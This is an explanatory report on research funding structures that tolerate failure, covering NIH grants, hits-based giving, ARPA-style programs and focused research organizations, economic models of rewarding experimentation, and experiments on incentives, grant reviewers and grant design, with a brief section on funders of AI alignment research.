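# Funding Structures That Tolerate Failure in High-Risk Research

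## Four ways to fund research that will probably fail

Failure-tolerant research funding comes with a commitment that the funder will not punish a researcher, manager or organization because a reasonable attempt failed. Funders make this commitment when they think some of the most valuable research is unlikely to succeed, so backing only likely winners would miss it. Hits-based giving, people-based funding, ARPA-style programs and focused research organizations are four ways to put this idea into practice. Each differs in its own way from the project grant, the usual form of support for academic scientists.

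### The ordinary project grant

A project grant pays for a specified plan of work, usually for three to five years. The standard one at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, is the R01. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes the funded work as a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project". NIH pays the money over one to five yearly periods, and a scientist who wants more must compete again. Under rules that NIH (2023) announced and that took effect in January 2025, reviewers score the importance of the research and, separately, its rigor and feasibility. They also check that the team has the expertise and resources it needs. For a renewal, they look at progress in the last funding period.

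*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how a panel of about twenty scientists scores an NIH application. Two to five of them read it closely, write critiques and give provisional scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The whole panel then discusses the application and scores it, and NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten. About half of the NIH institutes used to set a cutoff on these scores, called a "payline", and fund most of the applications that fell within it. NIH stopped relying on paylines in January 2026 (NIH, 2025), and the institutes now weigh scores together with their priorities, their budgets and the applicant's career stage. NIH still averages the scores, according to *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026), though in August 2026 it was consulting on new ways to report the results.

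R01-type grants have also become harder to win. Applications rose while NIH made fewer awards, so the success rate fell from 21.6% in fiscal year 2023 to 13.0% in 2025 (NIH, *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*, 2026).

Applicants have good reason to propose safe work in such a system. Many of them pay their staff, and often themselves, out of grants, and Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, point out that losing one can close a laboratory and end a career. They add that applicants who believe panels punish risk will propose safer work even if reviewers are not biased. Some survey evidence fits this account. Fast Grants, a quick-decision program for Covid-19 research, surveyed its recipients, and 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints (*What we learned doing Fast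 Grants*, Marginal Revolution, 2021). These were scientists chosen by one unusual program, and they were describing intentions. Nobody knows whether the research they had in mind would have been better.

Scoring is part of the problem with how reviewers judge proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe a reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough but must express both the value of the result and its likelihood in a single number. The score comes out low, and on paper the project looks the same as one that will almost certainly yield something minor. Reviewers also tend to read proposals cautiously. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock critiques, found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

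Averaging reviewers' scores can also work against proposals that divide them. Suppose ten reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 1 is best. All ten give the first a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 6. The first ranks higher, with an average of 3.0 against 3.5, although half the panel thought the second exceptional. Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding to rank proposals with made-up score distributions. The researchers accepted an average 0.1 points worse for each extra unit of variance, a measure of how far scores spread. At that rate, the second proposal's variance of 6.25 is worth about 0.6 points, enough to put it narrowly ahead. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that averaging is less favorable to divisive proposals than the scientists who sit on the panels would be.

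Panel discussion may also hurt novel proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, in which individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. The overall funding rate was 21.4%.

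The largest body of evidence on what happens to risky work after the first grant comes from Azoulay and Greenblatt, who followed 103,164 R01 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. They had no access to the proposals, so they inferred risk from the papers that each grant produced, in four ways. When they compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, the riskiest were less likely to win renewal on every measure:

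| How the study measured risk | Gap in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Papers at both extremes of citation, hits and flops | 9.5 |
| Papers that displaced the earlier work they built on | 11.1 |
| A move away from the investigator's previous topics | 6.9 |
| Topics that no peer with NIH funding was studying | 4.0 |

These findings are associations, and the data exclude grants that produced no papers, which must include some of the clearest failures. A penalty also isn't always a mistake, since a funder may be right to demand more of riskier projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt think funders demand too much, partly because the penalty was larger for new investigators and in novel fields, where reviewers know least about what a project might be worth. They also found that novelty itself was associated with higher renewal rates. This conflicts with most of the studies that Franzoni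 and Veugelers review, in which novel proposals or their authors fared worse. The conflict may come partly from the measures used and partly from the difference between winning a first grant and renewing one, but in any case novelty and risk are poor proxies for each other.

### Where the loss falls

A funder with hundreds of unrelated projects can absorb a failure far more easily than a scientist with one laboratory, but project grants leave much of the risk with the scientist. The four alternatives move that risk away from the scientist.

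In hits-based giving, the funder absorbs losses across its whole portfolio. It chooses grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It accepts that most grants may fail, since a few successes provide most of the total value. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder regards them as equally promising. It also doesn't require its decision-makers to agree, because it believes compromise filters out unusual ideas. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with the foundation of Cari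 Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

People-based funding gives researchers long, flexible support based on their record and promise, without requiring them to deliver a fixed plan. A researcher with several years of funding can lose two of them to a dead end and still have results to show at the next review. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, funds researchers this way. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) contrasts HHMI's tolerance of early failure with NIH's short review cycles.

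An ARPA-style program has a technical goal, a time limit and one program manager who picks, redirects and stops projects. The model is named after the US defense research agency now called DARPA. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, it funds competing approaches to the same problem in parallel and increases funding in stages as teams meet interim milestones. A project can therefore fail without ending the program, provided a competing approach works. Franzoni and Veugelers doubt that staged funding would suit most of natural science, where much research needs expensive equipment from the start and offers few quick tests.

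A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up with a full-time team and a fixed lifespan, set up to produce one tool, dataset or method as a public good. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) places it in a gap between universities, which reward publishable results over large team efforts, and companies, which need something to sell. If the work fails, the organization closes on schedule, with no permanent institute to maintain and no one's professorship depending on the outcome.

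### What counts as a failure

"Failure" can mean at least three things. An honest negative result comes from a sound project whose idea turns out to be wrong. A badly run project ends without showing whether the idea was right, because the team hired late, botched the measurements or never finished. A harmful project leaves the world worse off than if nobody had funded it.

Azoulay and Greenblatt make a similar distinction between scientific risk, which depends on how nature works, and execution risk, which depends on whether a team can carry out its plan. When laboratories raced to make insulin from recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, experts saw little scientific risk but much execution risk. Early work on cancer immunotherapy carried large scientific risk, because nobody knew whether a treatment could attack tumors and spare healthy tissue. A negative answer to such a question has some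 value to everyone else in the field, even if the scientist who found it gets little credit.

All four structures are designed to tolerate honest negative results, but they handle bad management differently. Coefficient Giving counts stalled and unfinished projects among the downsides of its approach, but it tries to screen them out beforehand by looking for strong track records and refusing projects for which it cannot say what success would look like. This is harder for a people-based funder, because in the early years a slow start on a difficult problem can look the same from outside as drift. The funder has to tolerate both for a while and tell them apart at renewal. An ARPA-style manager can stop a team without waiting for renewal, as readily for poor work as for a failed idea. An FRO's planned end limits the total loss, but until then everything depends on one team's competence.

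None of the four approaches is meant to tolerate harm, but a simple expected-value calculation can hide that risk. In Coefficient Giving's example, the worst outcome is that $1 million buys nothing. If the grant instead had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, a 10% chance of causing 5,000 and an 80% chance of doing nothing, its expected value would be zero. Coefficient Giving also considers how much damage a misguided project could do and aims for grants whose worst case is acceptable. Milestones and closing dates give less protection because they limit spending but cannot undo damage.

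### Selection, treatment and the counterfactual

Suppose a foundation gives ten biologists long, flexible grants, and over the next decade they publish six landmark papers. Ten biologists on project grants publish two. It is tempting to credit the flexible grants with the difference of four. But the foundation chose its ten with care, and perhaps they would have published five landmark papers on ordinary project grants. That five is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same people without the new terms. It splits the gap in two:

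6 − 2 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2)

The flexible terms caused one extra paper, which is the treatment effect. The other three are a selection effect, because the foundation picked better scientists. A foundation may be pleased with both, since picking well is a skill. But another funder that copies the grant terms without that skill can expect only one extra paper.

Nobody observes the five, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by finding scientists who resemble the foundation's ten in age, field and publications but did not get its money. This works only to the extent that the two groups are alike. If the foundation's staff noticed something that no publication record shows, such as a promising idea mentioned over lunch, researchers will mistake part of the selection effect for a treatment effect. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would solve the problem, because winning would not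 depend on talent.

Even a good comparison group can make a grant look more effective than it is. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund research with high risk and high potential gain. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, whose results Franzoni and Veugelers summarize, compared winners of ERC grants with losing applicants before and after the decision. They found that the grant had no significant effect on how much highly novel research senior scientists did. For junior scientists the effect was positive, but partly because the losers cut back on novel work, perhaps to prepare a safer application for the next round.

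The same question applies to any single success a funder claims. If another donor would have paid for the work a few months later, the grant only brought the discovery forward by that much.

### Alignment research and its funders

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies do some of it themselves and pay for some outside work. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. One of its grantees, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). *Open questions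 in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) also lists employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn as funders. Chen suspects that much of this money would shrink if AI company valuations crashed.

Coefficient Giving did not have to change its general approach much to fund alignment research. It already expected to back individual researchers with speculative ideas about very large risks, and alignment had plenty of those. The field also has gaps of the kind that FROs were designed to fill. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder can hardly wait for an established laboratory to apply to work on such problems. However, harm is a more serious possibility here than in most basic science. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the skills a model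 uses to find and patch software flaws can also help attackers exploit them, so a safety project can meet all its technical goals and still do damage.

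## What economic theory says about tolerating early failure

A funder who wants bolder work than project grants encourage has to change what researchers expect to happen if they fail. Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which one party pays another for work that it cannot fully observe. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) used such a model to work out how to reward someone for trying an untested method. The paper is mainly about companies and their executives, but much of the reasoning also applies to funders and researchers.

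### When a new method is worth trying

Manso's model has two periods. In each one the researcher chooses a method, and the work either succeeds or fails. The old method succeeds with a known probability, p. The new method's probability of success is unknown, so the researcher starts with an estimate, q, and revises it after the first result. One success raises the estimate to q⁺. Manso looks at cases where q < p < q⁺, so the new method looks worse than the old one at first but better once it has worked.

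Suppose the researcher tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the old one after a failure. The expected number of successes is

q + (q × q⁺) + (1 − q) × p

Using the old method twice yields 2p. Trying the new one first is at least as good when

q ≥ p ÷ (1 + q⁺ − p)

The right-hand side is smaller than p, so it can make sense to accept a lower chance of success now in order to learn from the attempt.

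For example, say the old method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 0.4 probability of being good. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 5% of the time if it isn't, so its initial chance of success is 0.39. One success raises that estimate to 0.83, and one failure lowers it to 0.11. The condition requires an initial chance of about 0.375, so the new method just qualifies. Trying it first yields 1.02 expected successes, against 1.00 for the old method.

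That advantage depends on what happens after a failure:

| After a failure in the first period | New method first | Old method first |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps the funding and can choose either method | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The researcher keeps the funding but cannot change method | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| The funding ends | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A researcher who loses the second period loses half an expected success under either method. But the new method fails in the first period 61% of the time and the old one only 50%, so the threat of losing the second period reduces expected successes more under the new method. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will now stay with the old method, although the new one was better for both sides without the threat.

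More time makes trying a new method more worthwhile, because the researcher can keep using it if it works. With three periods, trying the new method first yields 1.65 expected successes against 1.50. Trying it first would still be better if a failure in the first period ended the funding, with 1.04 expected successes against 1.00. Rewarding success for long enough can therefore make up for some intolerance of failure.

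### What the best contract pays for

So far the researcher and the funder have wanted the same thing. Manso then adds the assumptions that work takes effort, that the researcher can shirk, and that the funder sees only successes and failures. The funder announces in advance what it will pay for each sequence of results, and payments cannot be negative.

To apply Manso's formulas to the example, assume that a period of honest work costs the researcher one unit of effort with either method, and that someone who shirks still succeeds a quarter of the time. The cheapest contracts that get the researcher to follow each plan are then:

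| Results over two periods | Pay to encourage the new method | Pay to encourage the old method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Success, then failure | 0 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then success | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0 |

Manso's main result is that, to encourage the new method, the funder pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. An early success is more likely with the old method, so a bonus for it would encourage the researcher to stay with that method. A second success is better evidence that the researcher tried the new method, because a new method that has worked once will probably work again. After a first failure, the researcher returns to the old method and still needs a reason to work hard, which the payment of 4.0 provides.

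The funder in this example pays nothing for two failures, but tolerates early failure by giving the researcher another chance and rewarding a later success in full. Manso finds that a funder should sometimes pay for the early failure too. This applies when the new method is demanding enough and so likely to fail at first that a failure is better evidence the researcher tried it than two successes would be. A researcher who fails twice can then earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

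Late rewards are not always best, however. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) describes a model in which the best contract gives the agent a larger share of an early success than of a late one, to create time pressure. Manso argues against paying for early success because an agent can achieve it with an old method. That objection does not apply if only a real solution counts as a success.

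### The value of being able to stop

A funder who never stops a failing project wastes money that could have paid for other attempts. Investors in new companies try to avoid this by paying in stages. They first pay a small amount for a test, then a larger amount only if the test goes well.

Suppose the first stage of a project costs $1 million, the second costs $4 million, and one project in five passes the first stage while the rest are worthless. A funder who stops the failures after the first stage spends an average of $1.8 million per project, so with $90 million they can start 50 projects and expect ten to pass. A funder who completes every project can start only 18 with the same money. They can expect three or four to pass, and will spend about $58 million on the second stages of worthless projects. To expect ten passes from 18 projects, they would need projects nearly three times as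 likely to pass.

*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) accepts that tolerating failure makes people more willing to start risky projects, but argues that a tolerant investor has to recover the cost of continuing after failures by demanding a larger share of the successes. That cost is highest for projects whose first stage reveals the most, because stopping them early saves the most money. The most experimental projects may therefore be unable to afford a tolerant investor, and nobody will fund them if every investor competes for entrepreneurs by promising tolerance.

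Universities and governments are partial exceptions, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, because they do not need to make a profit. But they still have budgets, and money spent on finishing a hopeless project cannot fund a new attempt.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a project that may or may not be feasible, where each period without success makes feasibility less likely. The efficient rule is to continue until the chance of success no longer justifies the cost, and then to stop for good. For example, suppose a project has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if it is, a 30% chance of succeeding in any given year, and a year's work costs a tenth of what success is worth. If the project has not yet succeeded, its chance of success is 15% in the first year, 12.4% in the second and 9.9% in the third, so the funder should pay for at most two years.

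The best stopping date can be earlier for a more able researcher. Ability raises the chance of success if the project is feasible, which is a reason to continue for longer. But it also makes failure stronger evidence that the project is not feasible, which can outweigh the first effect.

### Protecting the person and ending the project

These two lines of argument are more compatible than they look. In the first example, the researcher gets 1.02 expected successes only by dropping the new method when it fails. A researcher who has to keep using it can expect 0.78, much less than one who never tries it. The researcher needs continued support, which a funder can offer while ending the failed project.

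*Experimentation and Project Selection* (Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri, 2016) describes one way to tolerate early failure. In one version of its model, both sides know the risky project's odds, but only the entrepreneur knows what the safe alternative is worth. The investor guarantees funding until a set date regardless of results, then continues it only if the project has had at least one success. The investor can combine this with a lump-sum payment on exit. Manso also allows for severance pay, which can encourage someone to try a new method even when the funder intends to dismiss them if it fails.

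In research, protection from the consequences of failure may come from outside the grant. When an agency ends projects early, as the US energy research agency ARPA-E does, a professor with a secure university salary loses the project but keeps the salary, while a scientist paid from the grant loses both.

The harder conflict is between tolerating failure and encouraging effort. A failed project may have been a bold attempt or a lazy one, and a funder who protects everyone protects both. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also encourages people to stay with the old method. Compared with what the project's prospects alone would justify, the funder should dismiss people more readily when shirking is the main danger and keep them on longer when the main danger is excessive caution.

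Ending a project early also destroys evidence about how hard its manager worked. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, consider a manager who is the first to learn that a project is likely to fail. To get an early warning, the employer has to pay more for it than for an unannounced failure, though less than for a success. This honesty costs the employer nothing extra if the project continues, because the final result still shows something about the manager's effort. But if the employer cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so the manager has less reason to work hard in the first place.

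Levitt and Snyder conclude that the employer should promise in advance to continue some projects even when it expects them to lose money. For a research funder, this means that even with a generous policy toward people, stopping their projects has drawbacks, including weaker effort on projects that have not failed yet.

### Why the promise has to come first

Researchers choose a method before they know whether it will work, so a funder who becomes forgiving only after a failure is too late to influence the choice. In the two-period example, let r be the researcher's estimate of the chance of keeping funding after a failure. The new method then yields 0.7155 + 0.305r expected successes, and the old one yields 0.75 + 0.25r. The new method is better only if r is above about 0.63. Applicants who put r at 0.5 would therefore choose the old method, even if the funder would always keep funding them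 after a failure.

Researchers have reason to doubt a funder's promise to keep supporting them after an early failure. Once the first attempt has failed, the funder already has whatever information it produced, and a new applicant may look like a better use of the money. The funder will then be tempted to break its promise.

Manso shows that encouraging the old method requires no long-term promise, since a series of short contracts works just as well. For the new method, short contracts always cost more than a long-term one and sometimes cannot work at all. They cannot work with the effort costs assumed above, because a bonus for success in the first period favors the old method, which succeeds more often for the same effort, and a bonus for failure favors shirking. Short grants with competitive renewal may therefore be adequate for conventional research but badly suited to risky work.

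A funder can make its promise to tolerate early failure more believable by writing it into a contract or by building a reputation for keeping it. Academic tenure works as such a contract. A funder can also pay the whole grant at the start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, point out that this protects a project from later funding shortages but makes the option to stop it less valuable.

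Ordinary multi-year grants do not guarantee funding for later years. Li (2026) notes in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* that an NIH award lists an amount for each future year "subject to the availability of funds and satisfactory progress of the project". Whether such a grant tolerates early failure depends on what researchers believe NIH will accept as satisfactory.

### Where research funding breaks the assumptions

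In Manso's model, the funder sees whether each period ended in success or failure. Real research funders often learn this from the researcher, and may not know the value of a result for many years. Li studies a researcher who privately learns that a project is promising. If the funder responds to good news by lowering the bonus for eventual success, the researcher will hide the news. Li finds that the funder does no better by tying pay to such reports than by announcing a schedule of success bonuses in advance. The funder can still learn something from which researchers choose to keep working.

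Research funders are also better informed than the funder in Manso's model. They read proposals, and some visit laboratories, so they have a fair idea of which methods people are using. Manso argues that a funder with such partial information should reward the choice of method as well as the result. The better a funder can observe the work, the less it has to rely on failure to judge how someone worked, and the more safely it can protect someone who made a serious attempt.

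No single funder controls a scientist's rewards, however. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) treat the scientific community as setting those rewards through jobs, prestige and funding. The community sees publications but not effort or risk, so it cannot tell whether a project produced nothing publishable because it was risky or because the scientist did too little work. It has to reward publication to encourage hard work, but doing so discourages risk. Very large rewards for major discoveries could offset this, but scientists would rather not have their livelihoods depend on them. In one numerical example, the system that scientists prefer produces about a fifth less scientific value than the most productive one. A grant that tolerates failure may therefore do little to encourage risk-taking by a young researcher whose next employer still counts papers.

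When several researchers explore in parallel, each can wait for the others to make the discovery. In *Incentives for Innovation*, Ederer and Manso describe an extension of Manso's model in which the solution is to tolerate early failure and reward the group for joint success. In their laboratory test of the original model, however, participants ran a simulated business individually.

The most important assumption in Manso's model may be that a failure with the new method does no more damage than a failure with the old one. Either failure just produces less than a success. In the two-period example, a researcher who tries the new method first will see it fail 0.67 times on average. If each of those failures did extra damage worth 3% of a success, the advantage of trying the new method would disappear. The example deliberately makes that advantage small, and a more promising method could be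 worth trying even if its failures did more damage. But a funder still has to estimate the damage before promising to tolerate failure.

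## Experiments on incentives, reviewers and grant terms

Manso's model predicts that people will try more new methods when they aren't penalized for early failure and are rewarded for later success. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this at Harvard Business School by having volunteers run a simulated lemonade stand. Later experiments looked at how reviewers score unusual proposals and what scientists say they would do with longer or larger grants. Most of these experiments assigned conditions at random, which rules out selection effects.

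### The lemonade stand

In each of the game's 20 periods, participants chose a location (the business district, a school or a stadium) and the lemonade's sugar content, lemon content, color and price. They then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback, for instance that the lemonade was too sweet.

Every participant started with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district and had never tried selling anywhere else. The advice was accurate, but selling cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school would have worked better. Adjusting the manager's recipe brought only small gains. Participants who moved to the school had to make large changes to at least two other things before they matched the old profits, so those who explored could expect to do worse at first.

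Ederer and Manso assigned people at random to one of five contracts. A hundred francs, the game's currency, were worth $1.

| Contract | Pay | People | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Profit share | Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% |
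| Exploration with termination | Half of the profits from periods 11–20, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Exploration with termination and a payoff | The termination contract, plus 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The results for the exploration contract matched the prediction of Manso's model. People on it could do badly in the first half without losing pay, and twice as many of them ended at the school as people on the profit share. They also made the highest average profits, 111 francs a period compared with 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for the profit share, but were paid less on average than either of the other groups.

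People on the fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they had no reason to work hard to find something better. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, against 31 for the exploration group, and only 55% of them kept careful notes, against 82%. The exploration group spent longer on decisions even in the first ten periods, when they were earning nothing. This offers some reassurance to funders who worry that forgiving early failure will encourage laziness, provided they still reward later success.

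The contracts may have hinted at what the experimenters wanted, since someone who earns nothing for ten periods might guess that they are meant to explore. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the profit-share and exploration contracts and had them roll a die to decide which one they got. Those who rolled the exploration contract were still more likely to end at the school (69%, compared with 39% of those who rolled the profit share).

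A second game, with 30 players in Los Angeles, followed Manso's two-period model more closely and showed when tolerating failure stops being useful. Players could prospect on a mountain that yielded gold half the time, try another that was either rich or empty, or stay at home at no cost. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 players tried it first under an exploration contract and nine did under a profit share. When the chance was 5%, 17 players on the exploration contract stayed at home in the first period, and an employer would have made more money with the profit share.

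### Adding a threat of termination

The two termination contracts test whether stopping people cancels the benefit of tolerating their early failures, and in this game it nearly did. People who faced termination without a payoff left the business district about as rarely as people on the profit share, and were only slightly more likely to end at the school. Participants said afterwards that the threat of termination had forced them to concentrate on the business district. The effect was strongest among the most risk-averse participants.

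The evidence that a payoff offsets the harm is weaker. The payoff was a modest 250 francs, which replaced about half of the 500 francs a manager would have earned in the second half from a stand making 100 francs a period. It increased exploration in the first ten periods from 47% to 59% of choices, a difference that just reached statistical significance.

The shares who ended at the school, 45% and 65%, exclude everyone whose game ended early, 13 people without the payoff and 21 with it. Those people had done badly in the first half, perhaps because they explored, so excluding them makes the two groups harder to compare. If they are counted as not having ended at the school, the shares fall to about 37% and 47%. Ederer and Manso also compared where everyone was selling at the end of period 10, and the payoff's advantage there was small enough to be due to chance. The harm from the threat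 showed up in both comparisons.

Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc threshold so that people could reach it without exploring, and they say their prediction depends crucially on this. If a funder sets a milestone that no existing method can meet, the threat of termination may instead push people toward new methods.

Termination ended the player's whole job, though players could abandon a bad location at any time and carry on. The experiment therefore supports protecting people from dismissal, but it did not test what happens when a manager closes a failing project and keeps paying the researcher.

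A replication is under way at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Huang (2025) registered the plan, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a week before the study began, as number 15485 in the American Economic Association's trial registry. The entry, last updated in March 2026, gives a planned end date of April 15, 2026 and lists no results. Only the Shanghai part includes the two termination contracts. The planned group sizes there are the same as in the original, so they may also be too small to show whether the payoff helps.

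### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Tolerant terms only help researchers who get the grant, and reviewers strongly influence who does. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real competition for new ideas about endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 of the 150 short proposals, picked at random, from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or what other reviewers thought.

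Boudreau and colleagues used standard medical keywords to measure how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own publications. Reviewers scored a proposal about one point lower when it was as close as possible to their expertise than when it was as far away as possible. The effect is causal because assignment was random, and the researchers think experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Their linear estimate was that scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposals. But scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. Peer review may therefore be a problem mainly for funders who want very unusual work rather than slightly unusual work.

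The novelty result is less secure than the one on expertise because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal and leave everything else about it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for the proposal's topic and format and the applicant's publication record. They had this information only for applicants from the university, so the adjusted analysis covered only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. They could not rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse on average.

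Novel work may also fare better once it is finished. University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) describes an observational study of 49 journals in the life and physical sciences that found no bias against novel manuscripts, though authors may not submit their strangest work. Journal reviewers can see whether an idea worked, whereas grant reviewers have to guess, so the two findings can both be right.

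### What happens when reviewers see each other's scores

Reviewers on a grant panel usually learn what their colleagues think before they give a final score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues isolated this step in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), using two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. One competition gave small prizes for ideas about using computation in health research, and the other gave five grants of up to $50,000 for work on the microbiome. After scoring a proposal online, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores, presented as those of other experts, and could then change their own.

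Reviewers seem to respond more to lower scores from others than to higher ones, but the size of the difference depends on the comparison. Lane and colleagues found that, relative to reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap comes from the design, because a reviewer who starts with a very high score has more room to go down than up and is also more likely to see lower scores from others. When Lane and colleagues kept only the middling initial scores, which could be paired with either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when they compared each reviewer's responses across several proposals.

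Reviewers in the microbiome competition also explained their decisions. After seeing lower scores from other reviewers, they mostly wrote about the proposal itself and often listed weaknesses they had missed. After seeing higher or similar scores, they were more likely to say that they trusted their own judgment or agreed with the others.

Lane and colleagues then looked at the 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Forty scores fell and 14 rose. The revisions would have replaced four of ten winners in one competition and two of five in the other. These numbers are small, but a similar tendency to lower scores in panel meetings could explain why novel proposals fared worse after discussion at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, as Franzoni and Veugelers describe. This explanation assumes a link between weaknesses and risk, but Lane and colleagues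 did not measure how risky the proposals were, and some of the newly noticed flaws were presumably real.

A funder could test one remedy cheaply by keeping the independent scores and comparing the proposals that would have won on those scores with the ones that won after discussion. This would at least show which proposals the discussion had removed.

### Disagreement and tight budgets

Carson and colleagues found in a survey that scientists would accept a slightly worse average score for a proposal that divided its reviewers, and they also tested when this preference gets stronger or weaker. In the main experiment, 313 researchers ranked sets of four projects, each with a title and abstract from a real grant and 30 reviewer scores. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation made a researcher 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, while raising the variance by one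 standard deviation added only 1.8 points.

Researchers who knew the topic well gave more weight to disagreement among reviewers, and those furthest from it gave it almost none. This complicates the finding that experts give lower scores, because a specialist may find more faults in a proposal and still think a split among reviewers is a reason to fund it. Replacing specialists with outsiders would raise proposals' scores but might not make the funder more willing to take risks.

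Carson and colleagues found no sign that bad scores counted for more than good ones, which seems to contradict Lane and colleagues. But Carson's participants weighed a complete set of other people's scores and gave none of their own, while the reviewers in Lane's medical competitions had just given a score when they learned that other experts disagreed. Negative scores may do harm mainly by making reviewers doubt their own favorable opinions. If so, a funder could avoid some of this harm by collecting scores before any discussion.

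Another 250 researchers chose four projects to fund out of ten, and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project that had divided reviewers more than the three they kept. When the budget grew instead, they showed no similar tendency to add a divisive project. If real panels behave the same way, the recent fall in NIH success rates will have made divisive proposals harder to fund, and restoring the money may not fully reverse this.

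Only 9.2% of the scientists invited to these two experiments completed them. Carson and colleagues applied the participants' preferences to four sets of review scores and found that only about 5% of funded projects would change, or 10% with the preferences of researchers close to the topic. Disagreement among reviewers is also an imperfect sign of risk, because a badly written proposal can split them as easily as a bold one.

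### Longer grants and larger grants

Funders often lengthen grants hoping that researchers will take more risks. HHMI gave this reason when it extended its appointments from five years to seven. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 US universities what they would do with a grant of a given size and length. They sent 130,000 emails and analyzed answers from 3,281 professors, according to their slides on the survey.

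Each professor imagined receiving between $100,000 and $2 million, to spend on any research over two to ten years. The researchers set the amount and duration at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the money would allow from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, projects further from their current research, larger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate and reliable results.

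Longer grants had no detectable effect on risk-taking across the whole sample, but they made tenured professors more willing to choose riskier projects. This fits the argument that a grant cannot protect a young scientist whose next employer will count papers. The finding about tenured professors is weaker evidence than the overall result because Myers and Tham found it by searching for groups that responded differently, and such searches can turn up patterns by chance.

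Longer grants also made professors less likely to say they would speed up their work. Larger grants led them to expand their existing work, while smaller ones more often led them to try something unrelated. All these effects were small. A realistic change of 15% to 30% in a grant's terms altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

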